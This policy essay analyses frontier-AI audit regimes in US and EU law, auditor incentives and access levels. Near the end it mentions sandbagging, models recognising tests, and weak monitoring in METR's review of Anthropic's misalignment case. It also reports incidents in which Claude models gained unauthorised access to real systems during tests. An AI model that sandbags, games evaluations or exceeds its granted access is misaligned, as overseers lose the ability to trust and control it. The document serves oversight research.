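The penalties are less balanced. A developer that broke its own framework could owe up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. A developer with an inadequate framework could owe the same amount for refusing an assessment, denying access or misleading the government about the result, but section 5's penalty clause does not cover inadequacy itself. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. Otherwise, a developer could apparently receive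 repeated poor assessments, respond to each on time and owe nothing. The Commerce Department might narrow this gap through the rules the bill directs it to write on when corrective action is mandatory. However, that direction appears among the rules for licensing IVOs, and it is unclear how far it would apply to developers.

The bill would give IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits, but a developer that passed both checks would gain neither a presumption of reasonable care nor a defense against liability.

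Its effect on state law is harder to predict. Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in certain areas, including outside audits for catastrophic risk. The word "enforcing" suggests that the ban covers existing laws such as Illinois's, but "new" could limit it to duties that states create later, or to duties beyond those in the federal law. Under the Illinois Act, the state would designate any federal rules with audit and reporting requirements at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer could then comply with the Act by following those rules instead. States could still apply general laws that don't target AI developers, which probably include negligence and product liability.

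None of this is law. The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, hoped for a committee session in September to amend and vote on it (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). But that month the Energy and Commerce chair, Brett Guthrie, declined to commit to a date and suggested that a vote might not come until the following year (Mark, *No AI regulation until next year*, 2026).

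By late November the lead sponsors had released a revised outline, described in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026). The outline would require outside evaluations of developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue and allow corrective orders if serious risks went unaddressed. Such orders could close the gap in the July bill's penalties. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce a new version.

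### A lax threshold that passes a compliance audit

Suppose a developer's framework covers the risk that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Before each release, staff recruit 100 volunteers with no laboratory training and ask them to complete a harmless task that requires similar skills. Half use the new model, and half use only ordinary reference materials. Under the framework, the model needs special safeguards only if at least 45 of the 50 volunteers who use it succeed.

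In the latest test, 5 of the 50 volunteers without the model succeed, and 30 of the 50 with it do. Since 30 is below 45, the developer releases the model without special safeguards.

A compliance auditor checks that the developer ran the test before the release with the promised number of volunteers, that staff recorded the results honestly, and that the right executive approved the decision. The auditor finds no deviation to explain and reports that the developer complied with its framework.

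An adequacy assessor sees from the same records that the model made amateurs six times as likely to succeed. The framework gives no reason for setting the threshold at 45, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. The assessor reports a material weakness and recommends lowering the threshold to 10 and adding a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions.

Now suppose a competitor already has a threshold of 10 and promises to install a filter before releasing any model that reaches it. Its model scores 12, but the engineers finish installing the filter two days after the release. The compliance auditor has to report a deviation, and the Illinois attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The first company owes nothing, although its model was more dangerous than the competitor's, even during the two days without the filter.

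This gives developers a reason to promise less. Illinois partly counters that by making frameworks public and requiring developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. A journalist or a rival could notice the threshold of 45 and ask about it. A compliance audit helps such critics, because arguing about a threshold achieves little if the company ignores it. But the argument would take place outside the audit, and the company could answer by pointing to a clean report.

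### Europe: outsiders who test the model

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets its obligations under the EU's AI Act. The chapter on safety and security applies to models that pose "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure.

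Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions. A developer can do without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe, on the risk in question, as a comparable model that has already gone through the process. It can also do without them if it searched early and in good faith, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The developer also has to explain to the EU's AI Office why it used no outside evaluators.

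The second exception is understandable, since few people can do this work, but a developer might misuse it. A company could deter all suitable applicants by offering low pay, awkward terms or little time.

These evaluators measure what the model can do, which a compliance auditor in Illinois need not do, but they do not audit the company. In the example above, they might run the volunteer test themselves and confirm that 30 people succeeded. The developer would still decide what number was acceptable, although it would have to justify its criteria to the AI Office. The code calls for the company itself to review each framework at least once a year, checking whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it.

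### Can anyone say what is adequate?

Critics of adequacy assessments can fairly object that nobody has agreed what "adequate" means. An accountant can check a company's books against established accounting rules, but no comparable rule sets how many volunteers may succeed before a model needs a filter. Developers can't be sure of meeting a standard they don't know in advance. A compliance audit is at least predictable, because the company has the criteria in writing.

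The FRONTIER Act would define risk reduction as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose one assessor values a model's benefits at $200 billion a year and the damage from a catastrophe at $10 trillion. The benefits then outweigh the risk as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 2% a year. Another assessor puts the benefits at $50 billion a year and the damage at $20 trillion, which gives a limit of 0.25%. The second limit is eight times as strict because the assessors used different estimates.

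The definition may also be too generous. Suppose the first assessor estimates the yearly risk at 1%, and a $10 million filter would halve it, preventing an expected $50 billion in damage each year. The model's benefits already outweigh its risk, so on a literal reading the developer can leave the filter out and still pass. A court in a negligence case would usually want to know why the company had refused such a cheap precaution. A better definition would require the benefits to outweigh the remaining risk and the developer to have taken the precautions that are clearly worth their cost.

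A compliance audit still requires someone to decide what is adequate, but it leaves that decision to the developer, which has the most to gain from a lenient answer. Assessors can also recognize a clear failure without agreeing on an exact limit. Two of them might disagree over whether the volunteer threshold should be 8 or 15, but both would reject 45.

Government minimum standards would settle some of the easier cases. The Commerce Department could, for example, forbid thresholds above a certain multiple of what people achieve without the model. That would improve compliance audits, because a developer could no longer pass by obeying a framework with a lower standard. The Illinois Act doesn't let its agency set such minimums, only recommend changes to the law in an annual report. The federal bill would give the Commerce Department this power, but the penalties in section 4 apply to violations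 of that section, which doesn't expressly require a framework to meet the department's minimums. A developer whose framework fell short would probably argue that the penalties don't apply.

For harder cases, the bill relies on expert judgment. An organization applying for an IVO license would have to submit its proposed tests and methods, and the Commerce Department could consult panels of experts before approving them. Courts already rely on similar judgment when doctors testify about whether another doctor's treatment was reasonable. METR's review of Anthropic's report on automated research suggests that expert judgment can work for AI too, because the reviewers gave reasons that other experts could dispute. But each IVO would propose its own methods, so two could reach different verdicts on the same developer. Publishing their reasons would expose such differences, but developers still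 wouldn't know which verdict to expect.

Any standard would also need frequent revision. Under the bill, IVOs would have to explain how their methods will keep pace with the technology, and could lose their licenses if those methods became obsolete. A model's risk can change within months, for instance if users discover a way around a filter, so an IVO could accept a developer's safeguards in January and reject them in July even if the developer had changed nothing. Developers may find this unfair. A reasonable compromise would be to give the developer a fixed period to meet the new standard, and to penalize it only if it misses the deadline.

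## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most audit markets, the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. Under this arrangement, an assessor who calls a developer's threshold too lax is criticizing a client. This can affect the auditor's judgment even without a bribe, because the auditor and rival firms that want the work all know that the company will choose again next year.

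### A small model of the conflict

Suppose an auditor finds a serious weakness and considers describing it as minor, or "shading" the report. Let F be the future fees that honesty would cost the auditor, p the chance that someone catches the shading, and L the auditor's loss in that case, including fines, damages and departing clients. For an auditor who cares only about money, shading pays when

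F > p × L

Suppose the developer pays $2 million a year and would keep a friendly auditor for another five years, so F is $10 million. If L is $50 million, the auditor gains from shading only when p is below 20%. At 5%, the expected loss from shading is $2.5 million, and the auditor comes out $7.5 million ahead. At 25%, the expected loss is $12.5 million, and the auditor comes out $2.5 million behind.

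A regulator could try to change any of these quantities. Raising L works only up to a point, because a small firm can't lose more than it owns, and at a 5% chance of detection L would have to exceed $200 million. Raising p is hard when the audit concerns a rare disaster. If there is a 2% chance that the weakness will cause an incident, and investigators would trace half of such incidents back to the audit, p is only 1%. Reducing F looks more promising. If nothing in the report can affect the auditor's future income, shading it isn't worth even a small chance of getting caught.

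Real auditors also have consciences and professional pride, so the model can't predict how many will slant their findings. It is more useful for seeing which rules change an auditor's incentives.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from a two-year field experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

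Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit an audit every year. The plant hired and paid the auditor, whose team visited in three seasons to measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. As safeguards, the rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

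The sample was all 473 plants that had to have this kind of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. By random selection, 233 plants entered a new system for 2009 and 2010, while 240 stayed in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
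- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

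Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and true pollution in both groups.

In the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, an air pollutant, they reported 7% of plants as over the limit, but the back-checks found that 59% were. Suspiciously, about 73% of the reported figures fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. A plant that narrowly complies attracts little attention, and an auditor can write down a number in that range without measuring anything.

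In the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors still shaded some readings, since 39% of the particulate readings they reported fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Several audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on recruiting more honest firms. This result also counts against the theory, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to Bazerman and others, that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

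About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the new system polluted less than plants in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the result comes from a few old-system plants with extreme readings, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate.

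After honest audits, the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because plants had little reason to fear severe penalties for smaller violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, compared with over 70% when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

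Plants were chosen at random for the new system, so the experiment can measure the effect of the package as a whole. It can't separate the effects of randomly assigning auditors, paying them centrally and back-checking their work, because every plant in the new system got all three together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which may mean the bonus made auditors more truthful, but something else might have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that surprise back-checks made auditors more accurate at plants in the old system.

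Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can shop for a lenient one. If a regulator assigns the auditor but the fee is too low, the auditor can't afford to take the measurements. Without back-checks, the auditor might just pocket the higher pay. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

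Gujarat's regulator adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which funded the study, the regulator's leadership approved random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, and the regulator put the changes into effect in 2015. Under the new scheme, according to J-PAL, software assigns the auditors so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the assignments, and the plants pay a fixed price for the audit. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment. But the rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, and another clause lets auditors accept work directly from the companies.

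This system would be harder to run for frontier AI than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of similar plants, numerical limits and 42 audit firms in the first year. In an AI back-check, a second team might rerun a fifth of the first team's tests on a saved copy of the same model. But an honest second team could easily get a different result by chance, such as 26 or 34 in the earlier example, where 30 of 50 amateurs completed a laboratory task. And if the question is whether safety staff can really delay a release, there is no measurement to repeat. Duflo and colleagues also suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs.

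### Ratings paid for by the borrower

Credit rating agencies are a closer comparison in one respect, because they sell expert judgment instead of measurements. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors once paid the two big American agencies for these grades, but in 1970 Moody's began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974.

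*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used that gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While S&P still charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise occurred only among bonds with a greater conflict of interest, measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. This is the pattern to expect when issuers pay, since an agency with more income at stake has more reason to be generous. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, similarly found that an issuer-paid agency's ratings differed more from an investor-paid agency's when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

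Higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same switch and argues that a contract with the issuer should give an agency better access to nonpublic information. After the change, issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones. Bonsall therefore thinks the higher ratings that Jiang and colleagues found were better informed. Both accounts could be partly right, because an agency can learn more about a client and also go easier on it.

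This result complicates applying the Gujarat reforms to AI. An auditor can measure a factory's wastewater without much help, but an AI auditor needs the developer's records, staff and models, and a developer may be more open with a firm it chose. A legal right of access would reduce that advantage. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings and that agencies inflate them to win business, but denies that ending issuer payment would be enough to make ratings accurate. An auditor with no reason to please the client may also have no reason to do careful work, so back-checks matter even when the client doesn't pay the auditor.

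### What California's new laws allow

On September 9, 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires companies to be audited. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law.

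Registration is fairly easy. An auditor supplies a business description, any certifications, and a standard operating procedure that lists the standards the auditor applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. Auditors don't have to pass an entrance exam, and the registry has to include a statement that a listing is not an endorsement. The public can report misconduct through the agency's website.

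The independence rules are more demanding:

- An auditor may not take an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a safety process that it designed for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
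- The people doing the audit may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the client while they are taking part in it.

The last rule became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. A 2025 draft would have barred auditors from working for the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final law apparently lets an auditor apply for a job with the developer right after signing a favorable report. For an individual auditor, a future salary from the developer may matter more than the audit firm's future fees.

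Under the law, "reasonable compensation" for the audit also does not by itself count as a forbidden interest. Illinois also bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer but leaves hiring them to the developer. These rules address unusual ties, such as owning the client's shares, but not an auditor's ordinary wish to keep a client.

Licensed accountants and accounting firms must also register, but the law treats them as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. Following those standards also satisfies its rules on what a report contains, as long as the report covers the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the state accountancy board. This exemption has a sensible basis, since accountants already have detailed independence rules and a body to enforce them. But PwC is an accounting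 firm, and independence rules alone would not have fixed its assessments of Facebook.

The other law, SB 813, requires the same agency to develop criteria for designating IVOs by January 1, 2028. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but the payment may not depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

That rule prevents the crudest arrangement, a bonus for a clean report, but it has little effect on the fee model. The $10 million at stake in that model consists of later contracts, which the developer can decline to renew without having put any condition in writing. "Market rates" may not help much either. In Gujarat, the market rate was too low to pay for the measurements because many plants wanted a favorable report rather than an accurate one. California's agency could address this when it writes the criteria, which must cover whether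 an IVO's financial relationships affect its judgment. For example, it could require multi-year contracts that the developer can't end early without giving a public reason.

### Other ways to choose and pay

Each alternative to a developer-hired auditor has its own cost and its own way of failing.

| Arrangement | Effect on the incentive to shade | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the auditor | The developer can't replace a strict auditor with a lenient one | Officials must know which firms can do the job | Officials may play favorites, or there may be too few firms to draw from at random |
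| Developers pay into a common fund | The developer doesn't control the auditor's fee | A levy, and someone to set fees that cover the work | Developers can still shop if they choose the auditor, and may lobby for a smaller fund |
| Auditors rotate | Fewer future fees are at stake | Each new auditor has to learn the company's systems | A reputation for leniency still attracts other clients |
| Government staff do the testing | No fees are at stake | Public salaries high enough to attract specialists | Vacancies and political pressure |
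| Developers must carry insurance | The insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk | Premiums | An insurer has little reason to worry about losses beyond its capital |

Rotation is the easiest option to add to the present system. In the fee model, a three-year limit leaves $4 million in future fees at stake in the first year, $2 million in the second and nothing in the third. With an expected loss of $2.5 million, the auditor would gain from shading only in the first year. Gujarat's old scheme had the same limit but still produced false reports. An auditor that has to leave one plant needs another to hire it, and the next plant may do so because it has heard that the firm is lenient. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of mandatory rotation for financial auditors in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

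Government testing removes the fee, but India's experience shows how it can go wrong. Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme because official inspections seemed to be failing. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in March 2025. Industry permits are also the largest source of revenue for several boards, which can give them a conflict of interest. An agency that tests AI models would have to compete with developers for staff.

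Mandatory insurance is the most ambitious alternative. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that independent verification organizations (IVOs) competing for developers' business will become more lenient. Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers assess the risk. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims.

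An insurer also wants the developer's business, so it still has a conflict of interest. But if it charges too little, it will lose money on claims. It also has a reason to keep checking after it signs the contract, and can require the developer to fix a fault to stay covered. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety certifier, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they demand safety. But much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never bought anything from the developer.

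Critics doubt that anyone can price a risk with so little history. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had loss records, and that they can charge more when a model is hard to evaluate. An annual policy can also keep up with fast-changing technology if events such as a new frontier training run trigger a reassessment.

Extreme catastrophes are a more serious problem, as Weil acknowledges. Suppose an insurer has covered a developer for up to $2 billion. A 1% chance of a $1 billion accident adds $10 million to the insurer's expected losses. A 0.01% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is a hundred times worse for society, at $1 billion in expected harm, but it adds only $200,000 to the insurer's expected losses because of the $2 billion cap. The insurer would therefore have fifty times as much reason to worry about the accident as about the catastrophe.

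Weil proposes supplementing the premium with other measures. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and be held accountable for false ones. All frontier developers might share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do, and the government could cover some losses beyond that. Weil also argues that many precautions, such as better containment and monitoring, reduce both ordinary accidents and disasters. That seems plausible for cyberattacks but less convincing for a filter on biological weapons questions, which might never prevent a routine insurance claim.

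Insurance also depends on liability law working well. If the health chatbot's user from the earlier example can't prove that prompt treatment would have saved their heart, the insurer pays nothing, and the 30 bad conversations may have little effect on the premium. The insurer cares about harm that courts will make it pay for, which can be much less than the harm people suffer. Where claims do succeed, an insurer would have good reason to pay for the red team's report and could demand a repair before the next renewal.

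### Are there enough auditors?

All these arrangements need competent AI auditors. In an August letter opposing AB 1405, the Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called the auditing field immature. It said the field lacked comprehensive audit standards, a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct and sufficient resources. The group doubted this would change by 2027, when the bill was then due to take effect, and preferred that companies carry out impact assessments of their own high-risk systems.

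The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already answered an earlier version of the objection in its legislative analysis, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The committee accepted that the field was young but named several working firms, including Holistic AI and Babl, and said much of the market existed because of New York City's law on auditing hiring software. Individuals could already earn certificates from professional bodies such as the Institute of Internal Auditors. The committee expected demand to bring in more firms, and pointed out that developers' tests of their own systems were just as unregulated.

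The committee's reply is persuasive for hiring software, because a competent statistician can learn to audit it. Judging whether a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon takes biologists, security specialists and people who know how to draw out a model's hidden abilities. A law can create demand for such people faster than anyone can train them. The later start date for California's registry gives the field two more years, but the first audits in Illinois are due to begin in 2028.

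Part of the industry's complaint, that auditors lack rules of professional conduct, is a better argument for AB 1405 than against it, because the law supplies some. Cost is a fairer objection. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported that the agency expected an earlier version of the registry to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If 50 auditors registered and had to cover the full cost, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which could drive away the small specialist firms that the field most needs. The agency can charge less if the state makes up the difference.

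A shortage of auditors could make them more independent, since a firm with a waiting list can replace a client it offends. The small number of clients is a bigger problem. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and an auditor that earns equal fees from four of them would lose a quarter of its income if it angered one into leaving. A large accounting firm would lose a much smaller share of its income, but it would have to hire people who know how to test a model.

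## What the auditor is allowed to see

Even an auditor with no fee at stake will get the wrong answer if the developer shows it the wrong material, so its access limits what it can honestly conclude. The health chatbot's auditor, for example, issued a clean report without seeing the red team's transcripts.

### From the public product to the meeting notes

Anyone with an ordinary account can test the public product and show that a chatbot gave dangerous advice on a particular day, as the Mount Sinai researchers did with ChatGPT Health. But an outsider usually can't tell exactly which version of the model answered, or whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. The company may also change the model or the filter the next day.

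A programming interface (API) lets the auditor's own software send thousands of questions and vary the settings. Brundage and colleagues treat API access with generous query limits as the minimum for examining a model. More queries let the auditor estimate the failure rate more precisely. If 30 of 200 conversations go wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 20%. If 750 of 5,000 go wrong, the range narrows to between 14% and 16%.

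An auditor who can switch off a model's safeguards can learn how much harm the model could help cause if they failed. When a finished product refuses to help with a pathogen, the auditor can't tell from the refusal alone whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard stopped it from answering. The difference matters because users sometimes find ways around safeguards.

Some auditors also get access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and activations (the values it computes while working on an answer). An auditor who can modify the weights can train the model a little further to check for abilities that ordinary questions did not bring out. Access to weights and activations may also help auditors detect "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test than it could.

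Training records include logs, samples of the training data and accounts of how the company used its computing power. They can show whether the developer trained a model on the questions later used to test it. They can also point to models the company didn't disclose. If a company's chips did 100 units of work last year and its disclosed projects explain only 80, the auditor should ask about the other 20. Brundage and colleagues warn that such accounting is technically hard, so less thorough audits will probably have to trust the company's figures.

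Internal deployment is a company's own use of its models, sometimes with broader permissions than any customer gets. An AI agent that can edit the company's code might do damage without reaching the public, and a test of the public chatbot would miss it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from such agents, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

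Decision records and staff interviews show how the company acted on what it knew. The minutes might record that an executive approved a release on Friday, and an engineer might explain that the test results arrived on Monday. Interviews also help an auditor judge other evidence because they can reveal who wrote a reassuring document and what they stood to gain from it.

These kinds of access can't replace one another. An auditor who has a model's full weights but can't interview staff could describe the model in detail without learning whether anyone at the company has the power to delay its release.

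### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose combine access, time and methods in four steps.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Time and rough cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions of one system, safety filters that can be switched off, some internal documents and key interviews | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
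| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of training logs, computing and decision records, interviews across departments | Months at least; $1 million or more | Negligence; policies that staff ignore; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
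| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records throughout the company, several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

A high level doesn't mean a good result. An auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

The largest step is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because at the two lower levels an auditor can find mistakes and carelessness but has to assume the company is not systematically lying. After an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. After an AAL-2 audit, it might report that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. AAL-4 is based partly on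 arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think a US-China agreement on AI safety might need it.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those within about three months of the state of the art. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but were unsure of both.

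Several of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that assess AI systems, so they stand to benefit from a larger market for audits. The contributors also describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Even so, cost is a weak objection for the companies the Illinois law covers. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of the revenue of a developer just above the law's $500 million threshold.

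An assurance level in Illinois auditors' reports would help readers who can't judge whether six interviews and a folder of test logs are a lot of evidence or a little.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's case on misalignment is a good test of how much a reviewer can learn from documents alone. Misalignment is the danger that a model acts against human intentions.

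Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argued that even if a model did turn out to be misaligned, monitoring and other safeguards might still prevent a catastrophe. But it rated these safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work against a model with the most pervasive kind of hidden misalignment.

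Jurkovic and colleagues had access only to the company's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had announced much wider access for METR five days before they published it, but they had begun the review under the older terms.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. But they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring about future models, since a more capable successor would remove the main reason for it even if Anthropic trained and monitored that model in exactly the same way.

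They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. A small calculation shows how someone can make this criticism and still agree that the risk was low. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned and the tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result reduces that chance to about 1% if the tests catch 90% of misaligned models, but only to about 7% if they catch 30%. The company can show the same clean result in both cases, so a reviewer needs to know how good the tests are.

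The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since describing how a monitor fails could help someone evade it. But readers of the public version couldn't correct for the omission, because they couldn't tell whether the missing evidence was good or bad for the company.

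METR had found problems with Anthropic's evidence before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an earlier risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that the report's evidence did not establish this. Part of Anthropic's case was a staff survey about using the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that the summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it.

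The October exercise is an encouraging precedent for mandatory review in one respect, because Anthropic gave outsiders unflattering material and let them publish a harsh judgment on it. A legislature could copy this by requiring developers to give the reviewer both the full and the public version of a report, as Anthropic did with its drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The reviewer could then warn the public if the cuts made the company look better.

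The rest of the arrangement would be a poor model for a law. Anthropic wrote the only document the reviewers used, and it could have vetoed their review. The review appeared about three months after the July date it assessed, by which time the company may have had newer models in use. On the scale above, a review of a single document would not reach even AAL-1, because that level requires the auditor to test the system. A voluntary arrangement would also probably miss the developers that most need a compulsory audit.

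### Volkswagen and the well-behaved version

A company can also pass a check by controlling what the checker measures. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test, in which a car sits on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The software monitored signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. If they matched the test, the car used its full pollution controls. On the road, it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

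The regulators had a clear standard, accurate instruments and a real car, but they got the wrong result for years. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the problem by putting portable equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software, but California's regulators retested them and still found too much pollution. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its diesels for the next year without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat on the tests.

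An AI model may also recognize a test without being programmed to, but a developer has simpler ways to influence an audit. It can choose which version the auditor examines. Developers keep many variants of a model, and Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the best-behaved variant and readers assume the rest are similar. The developer can also schedule the audit just before it gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter, or select the data it hands over, such as 500 transcripts from a quiet week.

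A company can give an auditor incomplete evidence without meaning to. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and believed it had covered the relevant ones. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An auditor who had received only the first collection would not have seen the fourth incident, but staff discovered the omission because they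 were preparing evidence for an outsider.

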